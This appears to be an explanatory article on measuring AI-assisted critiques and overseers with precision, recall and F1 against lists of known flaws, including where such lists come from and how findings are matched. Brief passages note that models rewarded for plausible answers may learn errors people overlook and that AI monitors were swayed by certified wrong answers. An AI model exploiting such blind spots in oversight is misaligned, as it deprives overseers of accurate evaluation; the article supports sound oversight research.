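# Precision and recall of AI-assisted critiques against lists of known flaws

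## Scoring an overseer by the flaws it reports

In research on AI oversight, precision and recall measure how well a reviewer finds the flaws in an AI system's output, such as a program or a summary. Recall is the share of the known flaws that the reviewer found, and precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that were correct. To compute either, experimenters need an output with some flaws they already know about.

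Such measures matter because people can no longer check much of what AI systems write, both because there is so much of it and because its errors can be hard to find. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that autonomous coding systems quickly produce more code than people can oversee thoroughly. By October 2025, the automated reviewer they helped build at OpenAI was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review AI-written answers to programming questions. The contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each answer and still missed many bugs. Undetected errors also do damage in training, because a model that people reward for answers that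 look right may learn to make the kinds of errors people overlook.

An overseer is whoever judges an AI output, whether a person, a model, or a person with a model's help. A protocol is a fixed way of organising the judging. In the simplest protocol, one person reads the output alone. In others, the person first sees a list of problems written by an AI critic. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also names debate, in which two AI agents argue before a judge, and prover-verifier games, in which a capable model has to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Researchers have to measure whether a protocol helps, because a more elaborate one does not guarantee better oversight. In the experiment behind *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who started from an automated review found no more of the deliberately inserted bugs than developers who reviewed the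 code by hand.

### Verdicts and lists of flaws

The easiest way to score an overseer is to have it declare each output correct or flawed, then compare its verdict with what the experimenters know. This scoring takes no judgement, but a verdict carries very little information. If half the outputs in a test are flawed, an overseer that guesses at random will be right about half the time, and an overseer that finds one flaw out of five gives the same verdict as one that finds all five.

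A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. Suppose a program crashes when its input is empty, and an overseer rejects it because it mistakenly believes the sorting routine is faulty. The verdict is right, but a programmer who acts on the review will rewrite a working routine and leave the crash unfixed. Models can also reach verdicts by shortcuts. A model that judges human-written summaries might recognise an author's style and guess that this author tends to make mistakes. Access to an answer key offers another shortcut, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that AI monitors flagged wrong physics solutions far less often when someone had certified the wrong answer as correct.

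The remedy is to make the overseer name the flaw. For example, in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), AI judges choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. The worse answer contains a flaw that the experimenters planted. An explanation earns credit only if it points out that specific flaw, so calling the other answer "more accurate" or naming a different flaw earns nothing.

Most real outputs can have several flaws, so it is natural to ask an overseer for a critique, a written list of the problems the overseer sees in an output. Each flaw claimed in a critique is a finding, whether or not the claim is true. For code review, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines a finding as a file path, a range of lines, a type (such as security or performance), a severity, a description and an optional suggested fix. The experimenters have their own list of flaws, the reference list,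 and each entry on it is a reference flaw. A matcher, which may be a person, a script or another model, then decides which findings and reference flaws describe the same flaw.

### The 2022 summarisation experiment

Scoring of this kind entered research on AI-assisted oversight with Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The team, at OpenAI, trained language models on human-written examples to do two jobs: summarise one aspect of a passage, and point out a flaw in such a summary. They then tested whether the model's criticism helped people. (They use "critique" for a single claimed flaw, so each of their critiques is one finding.)

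The participants were contractors who already worked for OpenAI as labellers. Each labeller got a question about a passage and a summary answering it, and was told to write as many different findings as possible. The summaries came from the model itself, from a person writing honestly, and from the same person writing a deliberately misleading summary with a severe but hard-to-spot flaw. Each kind of summary appeared with and without help, which made six conditions, and six different labellers covered them for every question. In the conditions with help, the labeller also saw up to eight model-written findings, with duplicates removed and the rest sorted by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness. The labeller could adopt any of these with a click and then edit the text. No labeller worked on a passage they had seen before.

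Assisted labellers reported about 50% more flaws than unassisted ones. They found a flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers. Assisted labellers took only slightly longer, mostly because they had more to write down. Reports of minor flaws increased the most, but reports of major and critical flaws also rose.

Saunders and colleagues saw that a longer list of complaints is weak evidence on its own, because labellers shown eight plausible criticisms might simply accept bad ones. They could check this using the misleading summaries, whose writers knew what was wrong with them. Each writer recorded the intended flaw (usually there was just one), checked whether any of the other labellers' findings covered it, and judged whether each finding was valid. Labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, each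 figure give or take five percentage points. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted findings and 71% of the assisted ones valid.

The first pair of numbers is in effect recall against a very short reference list, and the second pair is a form of precision. Assistance raised recall a good deal and left precision almost unchanged, which answers the worry fairly well. But an overseer who reports more findings at the same precision also reports more invalid ones. The average number of valid findings rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and at those rates of precision the number of invalid findings must have risen too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

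The task was easy, which limits how far the result generalizes. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries. The paper's lasting contribution was the method of checking people's findings against a flaw recorded in advance.

### Counting hits, misses and false reports

With a reference list in hand, the score starts from three counts.

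- A true positive (TP) is a reference flaw that the overseer reported: a finding and a list entry that match.
- A false positive (FP) is a finding that matches nothing on the list.
- A false negative (FN) is a reference flaw that no finding matches.

The names come from statistics, and "false positive" is a little treacherous in this setting, since it describes a finding's relation to the list. A false finding, one that describes no real flaw, is a narrower thing. If every match pairs one finding with one reference flaw, then TP + FP is the number of findings, TP + FN is the length of the list, and

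precision P = TP / (TP + FP)

recall R = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision and recall are each easy to inflate if the other is ignored. *VeriPhy* (2026), which tests AI critics on 304 annotated flaws in 149 video clips, points out that a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. An overseer who reports only the most blatant bug in a program can have a precision of 1.

Critiques in practice fall between these extremes and are harder to rank. McAleese and colleagues pose the case of two critiques of the same buggy program. One describes a serious bug correctly and adds a false claim. The other points out two minor quibbles and contains no errors. The first is partly wrong and arguably the more useful of the two. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to say how much a missed flaw matters compared with a false report, and a combined score builds in an answer to that. The usual one is F1, the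 harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two, which is why people prefer it here to an ordinary average. If an overseer submits 250 findings on a program with five reference flaws and hits all five, recall is 1 and precision is 0.02. The ordinary average is 0.51, which makes a useless review look respectable, while F1 is 0.04.

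F1 is one member of a family. The general form, F-beta, has an adjustable number b (the "beta" of the name):

F-beta = (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R)

Setting b to 1 gives F1. A larger b gives recall more weight and a smaller b gives precision more. Writing the same formula in terms of the counts makes the role of b easier to see:

F-beta = (1 + b²)TP / ((1 + b²)TP + b²FN + FP)

In the denominator each missed flaw weighs b² times as much as each unmatched finding. With b at 1 they weigh the same.

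### A worked example

In this example, overseers use two protocols to review an AI-written program with five reference flaws, R1 to R5. In protocol A, a person works alone and makes four findings. Three match R1, R2 and R3, and one matches no reference flaw. In protocol B, a person works with an AI critic and makes ten findings. Four match R1 to R4, and six match no reference flaw.

| | Protocol A (person alone) | Protocol B (person with AI critic) |
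|---|---|---|
| Findings | 4 | 10 |
| True positives | 3 | 4 |
| False positives | 1 | 6 |
| False negatives | 2 | 1 |
| Precision | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Recall | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Protocol B found every flaw that A found and one more, but it also reported five more unmatched findings. A therefore has higher precision and a higher F1 score, while B has higher recall.

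Real results show the same tension, usually with lower numbers. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compares AI reviews made in a fresh session with reviews made in the session that produced the work, on thirty artifacts with about five known errors each. Reviews in the original session averaged more findings (5.6 against 4.5) and had slightly better recall (28.3% against 27.1%), but their precision was lower (26.2% against 31.5%). The fresh session had the higher F1, 28.6% against 27.1%. Its average precision and recall would give an F1 of 29.1%, but the experimenters computed F1 for each artifact and then averaged the results.

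Statisticians normally use a fourth count, true negatives, which are the cases where nothing was wrong and the reviewer rightly reported nothing. In a medical test, each healthy patient with a clear result is a true negative. True negatives can't be counted for a free-text critique, because the false things an overseer could have written about a program but didn't are endless, and there is no natural way to divide them into countable items. The same difficulty arises when software looks for objects in photographs. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) explains that the number of boxes a detector correctly doesn't draw is effectively infinite.

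Inventing a number of opportunities for a false report does not help, because the result then depends mostly on that arbitrary choice. If the program is assumed to offer 1,000 such opportunities, accuracy, the share of all cases handled correctly, is 0.997 for protocol A and 0.993 for protocol B. An overseer who reports no flaws scores 0.995, more than B. With only ten opportunities, A scores 0.80 and B 0.53. The false positive rate has the same defect, because true negatives enter its denominator.

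The Matthews correlation coefficient (the MCC of that paper's title) is a score that uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

As TN grows without limit, FP·FN becomes negligible beside TP·TN, and the last two factors under the root are each approximately TN. TN then cancels, leaving TP / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)), which equals √(P·R). This gives 0.67 and 0.57 for the two protocols, ranking them in the same order as F1. Leaving out the true negatives therefore matters less than one might expect, at least for this score.

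The assumptions behind the three remaining counts are a more serious problem. Calling B's six unmatched findings errors assumes that the reference list is complete. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) does not make this assumption. Its reference list does not contain every vulnerability in a code change, and several findings may describe the same defect, so the study reports the number of findings per task as a reading burden and does not treat unmatched findings as necessarily false. The counts also assume that the matcher paired findings with flaws correctly and that every pairing is a plain yes or no. They treat all flaws as equally serious, whereas *Bigger Isn't Always Better* also computes a version of F1 in which a critical finding counts eight times as much as a low-severity one. F1 also gives a missed flaw and an unmatched finding the same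 weight, regardless of how much harm either would do in practice. If some of B's six unmatched findings were real bugs that nobody had listed, or if R4 was the one flaw that could bring the program down, protocol A may not have given the better review.

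## Where reference lists come from and what they leave out

The scores of protocols A and B depend on R1 to R5, five flaws that somebody had to make or find before any overseer saw the program. Such flaws usually come from one of four sources. People plant them, models plant them and people check the results, experts annotate mistakes that a model made unprompted, or experimenters collect flaws that someone later caught or fixed. The choice of source matters because the same critique can score well against one kind of list and badly against another.

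### Planted flaws

Whoever plants a flaw knows what and where it is. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert reference bugs into model-written code. The hard part is planting flaws that are difficult to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with an AI model to put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy to find that the results could not distinguish between the AI reviewers. Harder errors came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

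A list of planted flaws, such as Litvak's, leaves out the mistakes the published papers already had. The reviewing systems produced between 125 and 704 findings each. Nobody knows how many of the findings that matched no planted flaw were correct, so Litvak could measure recall but not precision.

Even planting a flaw can create another that the list omits. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, Xue (2026) planted rule violations in the records of a simulated trading agent and had AI auditors look for them. One edit changed the agent's intended trade so that it no longer matched the approved trade. This broke a second rule, which requires a recorded explanation for any such difference. The answer key listed only one violation, so an auditor that reported the other lost marks for a valid finding. Xue then wrote two separate programs to check the rules and kept only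 the records in which they found exactly the planned violations. The new list is complete only for the rules that the programs cover.

Models can plant flaws much more cheaply than people can, but some of those flaws are not real. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a manual audit of 40 model-planted errors in scientific papers found that 33 were valid, 2 were not errors and 5 were ambiguous. *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 such errors, does not guarantee that all of them are valid. An invalid entry lowers a careful overseer's recall because the overseer has no reason to report it.

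Planted flaws also tend to be easier to catch than natural ones. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. The planted bugs were single changes to correct code, such as a swapped operator, and the natural ones were mistakes models had made while writing the code. Twelve AI reviewers judged each design, accepting it in 9 of 504 cases with a planted bug and 28 of 504 with a natural one. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas code containing a model's own bug looks right throughout.

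The gap was much wider in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested a system that answers questions from a database and withholds doubtful answers. The system's rule-based checks stopped every planted error of the kinds they covered, and its checks by an AI judge stopped 70–90%. But the system withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself, which is not much more than the third to two-fifths of correct answers it withheld.

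Some planted flaws pass for natural ones. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), judges with more than five years of Python experience could not reliably tell model-planted bugs from natural bugs. But a collection can be unrepresentative even if every flaw in it looks real. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 164 of 196 model-written faulty programs for students' work. Yet nearly half of the model's errors were faulty conditions and another fifth were boundary mistakes, while 28% of the students' programs had errors outside the named categories. An overseer could score well on such a list and still do badly on the mixture of errors that students make.

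### Annotated flaws

When experts annotate mistakes that a model made unprompted, the flaws are natural, but the experts often disagree about which ones exist. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists corrected AI-written reports. Of the 369 sentences that at least one of them flagged, 295 (80%) were flagged by only one. In those cases, the other two may have missed a real error, or the objection may have been mistaken.

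When several annotators make lists, experimenters can merge the lists or keep only the items the annotators agree on. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) measured recall both ways for a model that extracts the legal issues from court judgments. The same output had a recall of 75.5% against issues listed by at least one of two annotators and 84.1% against only those listed by both. Only 20 of the 50 judgments had a second annotator.

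Merging doesn't make a list complete either. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) has a curated list of 136 issues in 50 code changes, which two other teams had worked on before. The list still lacked an off-by-one error that ten automated reviewers reported.

### Flaws that someone caught later

A published correction is good evidence that a flaw was real. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 91 errors in 83 scientific papers, including only errors that the papers' own authors had admitted. The evidence for the natural flaws in this set, called SPOT, is therefore unusually firm. But somebody noticed these flaws and thought them worth correcting, so they may be more serious or more visible than other flaws.

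There is also little reason to think such lists are complete. In SPOT, 76 of the 83 papers have exactly one listed error. Son and colleagues nevertheless treat the list as exhaustive and count every other finding as false, because their case studies suggested that models rarely find real errors outside it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) is more cautious about a similar list, drawn from mathematics papers that their authors later corrected. That list covers only the mistakes the authors disclosed, so some findings will inevitably match nothing on it.

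Measured recall also depends on who caught the listed flaws and when. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that human reviewers had caught before a code change went into the main program, and bugs that people noticed only afterwards. In its top five comments, the best AI reviewer named 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed. A list drawn only from review comments would therefore have overstated the AI reviewer's recall.

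### Splitting and merging entries

Two people who know the same facts about a program can write lists of different lengths. Suppose R1 is a missing check for empty input, which makes the program crash in two places. One person might list the missing check, while another lists the two crashes separately as R1a and R1b, so the list has six entries instead of five.

Both protocols reported R1. How the split affects their recall depends on whether that finding counts as a match for one of the new entries or for both.

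| Reference list | Entries | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| R1 split, credit for one half | 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| R1 split, credit for both halves | 6 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| R1 and R2 merged | 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Recall for A ranges from 0.50 to 0.67 even though the critique and the program are the same. B stays ahead in every row because both protocols found R1 and R2. Splitting R4, which only B found, would change the comparison more, because splitting a flaw in effect doubles its weight. If B got credit for both halves, its recall would be 5/6 and A's would be 3/6, and the gap would grow from 0.20 to 0.33.

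Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured this effect on medical grading rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. They split entries that bundled several requirements into separate entries worth the same total, then had the same grader re-mark the same answers. Splitting entries that required all of several things raised scores by 18.9 points on the affected conversations, because answers that met only some of the requirements now earned partial credit. Splitting entries that required at least one of several things lowered scores by between 8 and 16 points. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change.

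A sensible rule is to give each root cause one entry, so that each entry corresponds to one repair. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to bugs that maintainers later fixed, and merging duplicates shortened the list from 2,501 entries to 2,457. The rule still requires judgement, since two functions that lack the same check may reflect one oversight or two.

### Leaving out flaws judged undetectable

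Neither protocol found R5. If the experimenters decide that no reviewer could reasonably have found it and drop it from the list, recall rises to 3/4 = 0.75 for A and 4/4 = 1.00 for B, even though neither critique has changed.

There can be good reasons to drop an entry. An overseer can't be blamed for missing a flaw that only outside information would reveal, and Son and colleagues removed such errors, including images duplicated across different papers. Yang and colleagues checked whether each of 40 sampled bugs was a concrete defect that a reviewer could have detected from the available context, and 37 were. Mahmud removed six of 120 supposedly faulty designs because they failed their tests only through quirks of the simulator. Those six had accounted for half of the missed bugs.

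It is harder to justify dropping a flaw just because nobody found it. In Litvak's test, seven of the 100 errors, all omissions, escaped every system. Dropping them would have raised the best system's recall from 71% to 76% and removed the evidence that the systems shared a blind spot. *CodeReviewBench* has six entries that none of 20 tools caught, and it suggests that they arguably don't belong on the list. Removing them would raise every tool's recall by a little under 5% in relative terms. Removing them might be right, but the tools' failure to catch them isn't enough to show that.

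Selecting flaws by type raises some overseers' recall and lowers others'. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) narrows SPOT to 29 "clearly verifiable" errors in equations and proofs, and a single call to a model now catches more than half of them. In 2025 the best model, o3, had a recall of 21.1% on the full set. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the selection also helped. Within four attempts, o3 found 37.8% of all SPOT errors and 62.6% of those in equations and proofs. GPT-4.1's recall fell from 17.8% overall to under 5% on equations and proofs, because it was best at spotting duplicated figures. It found 44.4% of those and o3 found none, so a list of figure errors alone would have ranked GPT-4.1 above o3.

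### The FindTheFlaws datasets

Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws because most oversight experiments had tested only whether a judge reached the right verdict. Its five datasets include planted and annotated flaws.

| Dataset | Material | Source of the flaws | What the experts or authors recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions in mathematics, science, engineering and finance | GPT-4 altered correct solutions, and the team reviewed them | The error and the step where it occurs |
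| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them | The step with the first error |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 put a bug into half of the programs | Whether the program works, and what is wrong with arguments about it |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Clinicians' criticisms of the answer |
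| CELS | 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | The models' own mistakes | Criticisms of each sentence by two or three experts |

For Modified TheoremQA, the team numbered the sentences of each correct solution before GPT-4 introduced an error, so that the error's location was easy to record. For GPQA Diamond Plus, experts tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, and they changed 165 of 198 drafts. Each flawed solution had to have one clear first error.

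Each bug in Python650 had to make its program fail a test, and the team kept only the bugs that GPT-4 missed. A failed test shows that a program is wrong but not why, so the team collected model-written arguments for and against each program, and programmers commented on what was wrong with the arguments. In the version called Meta Python650, the overseer judges one of these arguments.

For Adversarial MedQA, Recchia and colleagues chose questions so that GPT-4 had answered 80% of them wrongly. Two clinicians assessed each answer without seeing the official key, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. The team left out of the tests the 97 questions for which neither clinician chose the key's answer, leaving 222. CELS has a stricter rule about agreement. A sentence counts as flawed only if at least two experts objected to it, and the tests leave out sentences to which only one objected.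 In the surgery arguments, 479 sentences drew an objection from only one expert and 598 from at least two, so the rule discarded 44% of the criticised sentences.

The datasets support two tasks. The overseer judges whether a solution is correct or flawed and explains any error. If the solution is actually flawed, a Claude model decides whether the explanation names the same error as the reference account. The explanation score is close to recall on a list with one entry. Recchia and colleagues do not report a corresponding precision for the errors named.

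| Dataset | Right verdict | Flaw identified | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Python650 | 92% | 60% | One annotator, graded against another |
| Adversarial MedQA | 58% | 34% | One outside clinician per question |
| CELS Law | 90% | 59% | One expert |
| CELS Lojban | 92% | 87% | One expert |
| CELS Surgery | 91% | 85% | Majority of three clinicians |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | not measured | 74% | A model that saw the correct and flawed solutions |
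| Modified TheoremQA | not measured | 93% | A model that saw the correct and flawed solutions |

The 93% on Modified TheoremQA therefore comes from a model, not from humans. The task was much easier than the overseers' because the model knew which solution was flawed and could compare it with a correct one.

A model can also give mostly correct verdicts but often fail to identify the flaw. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 70% of the time, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (75%) and o3-mini (76%). But it identified the flaw in only 41% of the flawed solutions, compared with 65% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% for o3-mini. On Meta Python650, GPT-4o did worse than the other two on both tasks, with 71% of verdicts right and 45% of flaws identified.

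### Why experts failed to identify the listed flaw

An expert who gets no credit may have missed the flaw, named a different real flaw, or described the right one in a way the grader rejected, so the 60% and the 34% are not reliable measures of the share of flaws that experts can find.

The verdicts help to separate these cases. On Meta Python650, the annotator rejected 91.6% of the flawed arguments, so outright acceptance explains at most 8.4 percentage points of the 40 lost on identification. In about 32% of the flawed arguments, at least, the annotator saw that something was wrong and gave an account that did not match the other annotator's. On Adversarial MedQA the clinicians rejected only 44% of the flawed answers. Most of the lost credit there comes from clinicians who accepted an answer that the key calls wrong. (The comparison is approximate, because the verdict figure covers 160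 flawed answers and the identification figure 125.)

Even that does not prove that the clinicians missed a mistake, because some of the disagreement may be about medicine. Most of the annotating clinicians trained in Britain, while the exam is American, and the two clinicians assigned to a question chose the same answer only 61% of the time.

The baselines from models that saw both solutions give a rough idea of how much credit is lost even when the flaw is easy to see. The loss was 7% on Modified TheoremQA and 26% on GPQA Diamond Plus, where experts had worked to disguise the error. The larger loss arose partly because reasonable readers can disagree about which misleading step is the first wrong one. Relying on a single annotator's comments can lower scores even more. A harder version of Meta Python650 contains arguments that reach the right verdict by faulty reasoning, and in most cases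 only one of the two annotators had noticed a flaw. The team used that annotator's comments as the reference and the other's as the human baseline. The baseline scored 26%, and a low score was almost guaranteed because the second annotator had usually missed the flaw.

Strict matching can't be the whole explanation, though. In a later version of the study, Recchia and colleagues tested newer models, and the best of them identified 77% of the flaws on Meta Python650 and 80% on Adversarial MedQA, so most of the reference accounts could be matched. The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to people, because an explanation that mentions several errors is more likely to include the expected one, and a model grader may prefer certain styles of explanation.

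How often the experts named another real flaw is unknown, because the grader could only label two explanations equivalent or different. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of how well models judge machine-learning research, has a separate grading label for a plausible flaw other than the planted one. A similar label for Meta Python650 would show how many of the annotator's unmatched explanations were also right.

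## When a finding counts as the listed flaw

Matching is easy when the overseer describes a flaw much as the list does. It is harder when the overseer points to the right line but misunderstands it, or describes a crash without knowing its cause. The matcher needs a test for such cases, and the choice of test can change a critique's score considerably.

Suppose the program in the worked example reads a file of orders and prints a report about them. The entry for R1 is "Line 12 of input.py loads the orders without checking for an empty file, so the report crashes." The crash happens in report.py, where line 40 divides by the number of orders to get an average and line 55 looks up the latest order. Both lines fail if there are no orders.

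### Six tests for sameness

| Test | A finding matches an entry if | What the overseer has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Same place | both name the same file and their line ranges overlap | A file and line numbers |
| Similar wording | at least half of the finding's main words also occur in the entry | Any text at all |
| Same type | both belong to the same category, such as missing checks | Enough detail to choose a category |
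| Same cause | both name the same mistake and explain in the same way how it leads to the failure | A diagnosis |
| Same consequence | both describe the same failure in the same circumstances | What goes wrong, and when |
| Same fix | repairing either problem would also repair the other | A repair, or enough detail for the matcher to work one out |

A script can compare line numbers and count shared words, so those tests are easy to run and repeat. But neither accounts for a finding's meaning. "The report crashes on an empty file" and "The report never crashes on an empty file" share nearly all their words but contradict each other. Experimenters can replace the count of shared words with a statistical measure of similarity in meaning, though they still have to choose a cut-off.

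Matching by type works only as well as the categories do. A program may lack a dozen different checks, and if "missing check" is a single category, a finding about any of them matches R1. Narrower categories would separate them, but people apply narrow categories less consistently. MeasuringU's *Frameworks for classifying UI problems* reviews evidence of this from usability research. In one scheme, the User Action Framework, an evaluator classifies a problem by making up to six increasingly specific decisions. When ten experts used it to classify 15 problems, their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.978 on the broadest decision and 0.299 on the narrowest.

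Judgements of cause can be even less consistent. When two evaluators applied a different scheme to 39 problems from a usability test, they agreed fairly well on other attributes, but their agreement on cause was close to chance (kappa 0.036). Cause is probably easier to judge in code than in usability tests, because a programmer can test a suspected line by changing it and running the program again, which isn't possible with a user's confusion.

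An overseer can say what goes wrong more easily than why, so matching a finding to a listed flaw by its consequences is easier than matching it by its cause. But two unrelated bugs can crash the same report on the same file, and matching by consequences would count them as the same flaw.

In her dissertation, *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, Capra (2006) used a precise form of the same-fix test, treating two problems as the same if fixing either one would also fix the other. She based this on a rule that Rolf Molich and Joe Dumas had used to compare usability reports, and PROBE applies the same idea to software bugs. The test has to hold in both directions because otherwise "this program needs rewriting from scratch" would match every flaw on the list, since a rewrite would fix them all.

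### The tests on six hard cases

Here are six findings that a matcher might have to compare with R1.

- Right line, wrong reason: "Line 12 of input.py never closes the file." (In fact the program does close it.)
- Symptom without the cause: "Line 40 of report.py divides by zero when there are no orders."
- Cause placed in another file: "main.py starts the report without checking for orders, so an empty file crashes it."
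- Vague finding: "Input handling is weak."
- Right fix, wrong explanation: "Line 12 of input.py should check for an empty file, because the sorting would never end." (In fact the sorting routine copes with an empty list.)
- One rewrite for two flaws: "Lines 10–16 of input.py skip the last order, so use the standard file reader instead."

| Finding | Place | Wording | Type | Cause | Consequence | Fix |
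|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right line, wrong reason | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Symptom without the cause | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Cause placed in another file | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Vague finding | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Right fix, wrong explanation | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| One rewrite for two flaws | yes | no | no | no | no | depends on the repair |

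Each of these findings matches R1 under at least one test and fails at least one other. The place test gives the oddest results. It accepts the false claim that line 12 leaves the file open and rejects the finding about main.py, which explains the crash correctly. The overseer thinks the check belongs in main.py and whoever wrote the list put it in input.py, but a check in either file would prevent both crashes. Matching by place also favours overseers who report a lot, because each extra finding is another chance to hit a listed line.

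The finding about line 40 is true and useful, but a programmer who fixes only what it describes will make the average safe and leave line 55 to crash. Checking for an empty file at line 12 would repair line 40, but guarding line 40 would not repair R1, so the same-fix test fails in one direction. If line 55 did not exist, guarding line 40 would prevent the only crash and the finding would match. Whether this overseer gets credit therefore depends on a line the overseer never mentioned. It also depends on which repair the matcher assumes, since the finding proposes none. A generous matcher might assume that anyone who looked into the division by zero would trace it back to line 12.

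"Input handling is weak" could refer to R1 or to any number of other flaws, real or imaginary. Capra's judges could mark a description as too vague to understand, and the mark stood if at least two of the three agreed. The same rule would stop an overseer from collecting credit for several reference flaws with a single empty sentence. (How much credit a half-right finding deserves is a separate question from whether it refers to the flaw at all.)

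Capra also took a description that contained only a solution to imply the problem that the solution would fix. By that rule, an overseer who writes only "line 12 should check for an empty file" has found R1. Adding a false reason about sorting doesn't make the repair worse, so it would be strange to withdraw the credit under the same-fix test. There is still a case for withholding it under the cause test, because a programmer who believes the explanation may later test the sorting routine, see that it handles empty lists, and delete the check as unnecessary.

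The finding about skipped orders reveals a gap in the same-fix test. Suppose R2 is the flaw that lines 10–16 skip the last order, and suppose the standard file reader reads every order and rejects empty files. Switching to that reader would then fix both R1 and R2. If the matcher treats the switch as the repair for each, the test counts the two list entries as one flaw. If the matcher instead considers the smallest change that would repair each, R1 needs a check and R2 needs a corrected loop, and neither change fixes the other flaw. The smallest change seems the better standard, because a complete rewrite can fix every flaw in a program.

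### How usability researchers matched problems

Usability researchers met these difficulties long before anyone scored AI critiques. They often ask several evaluators to list the problems in the same design, then have to work out which evaluators found the same ones. *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) describes four early experiments in which evaluators wrote reports on an interface and the researchers matched each report against their own list of its problems. The researchers gave credit for mentioning a problem even if the description was incomplete. They also had to revise every list after a first pass through the reports, because the evaluators had noticed problems the researchers had missed.

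Some usability methods predict a design's problems by analysis, and researchers check those predictions against the problems that real users run into. Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson (1997), in *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports*, argued that existing ways of matching predicted problems with actual ones lacked rigour or did not generalize. They set out requirements for better procedures and, for one key requirement, proposed a structured format for reporting problems, designed to improve the quality of the matches. The same reasoning applies to AI oversight, where the format of a critique limits which tests a matcher can use. A matcher can't compare causes, for example, if the overseer has written down only a symptom.

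In *Usability problem reports for comparative studies*, Vermeeren, Attema and colleagues compared reports from three professional laboratories, in Turkey, the Netherlands and Britain, that had all tested the controls of the same oven. Some descriptions were so ambiguous or incomplete that the researchers had to go back to the original data to identify the problem. But when the laboratories reanalysed their tests using a common structured method, they agreed with one another no better than before. The method could still make a single analyst more consistent, and it made it easier to trace a finding back to the observation behind it.

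The most direct comparison of matching rules is by Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*. They gave 52 novice evaluators the same set of problem descriptions, taken from three studies in which users had thought aloud while working. The evaluators were computer science undergraduates who had each run at least one such study themselves. They grouped the descriptions using one of four techniques:

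- by how similar the solutions to the problems were
- by setting priorities for the owner of the application
- by a model of usability problems from Lavery and colleagues
- by the User Action Framework

With different techniques, evaluators grouped different numbers of problems, left different numbers as unique, and matched different problems with one another. They also reported paying attention to different things. Everyone started from the same descriptions, so differences in what they had noticed about the application can't explain this.

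In *Argumentation Models for Usability Problem Analysis in Individual and Collaborative Settings*, Hvannberg, Law and Halldórsdóttir (2018) found that evaluators agreed least when matching by similar solutions, the closest of the four methods to the same-fix test. This is a concern for anyone who likes the test for its precision, but there are a few reasons to expect better results with code. Designers can usually fix a confusing screen in many ways, so two evaluators may imagine quite different solutions to one problem. "Similar solutions" is also a looser standard than Capra's rule that each repair must work for both problems. And with a program, the matcher doesn't have to imagine the repair, because somebody can make it and rerun the test that R1 causes to fail.

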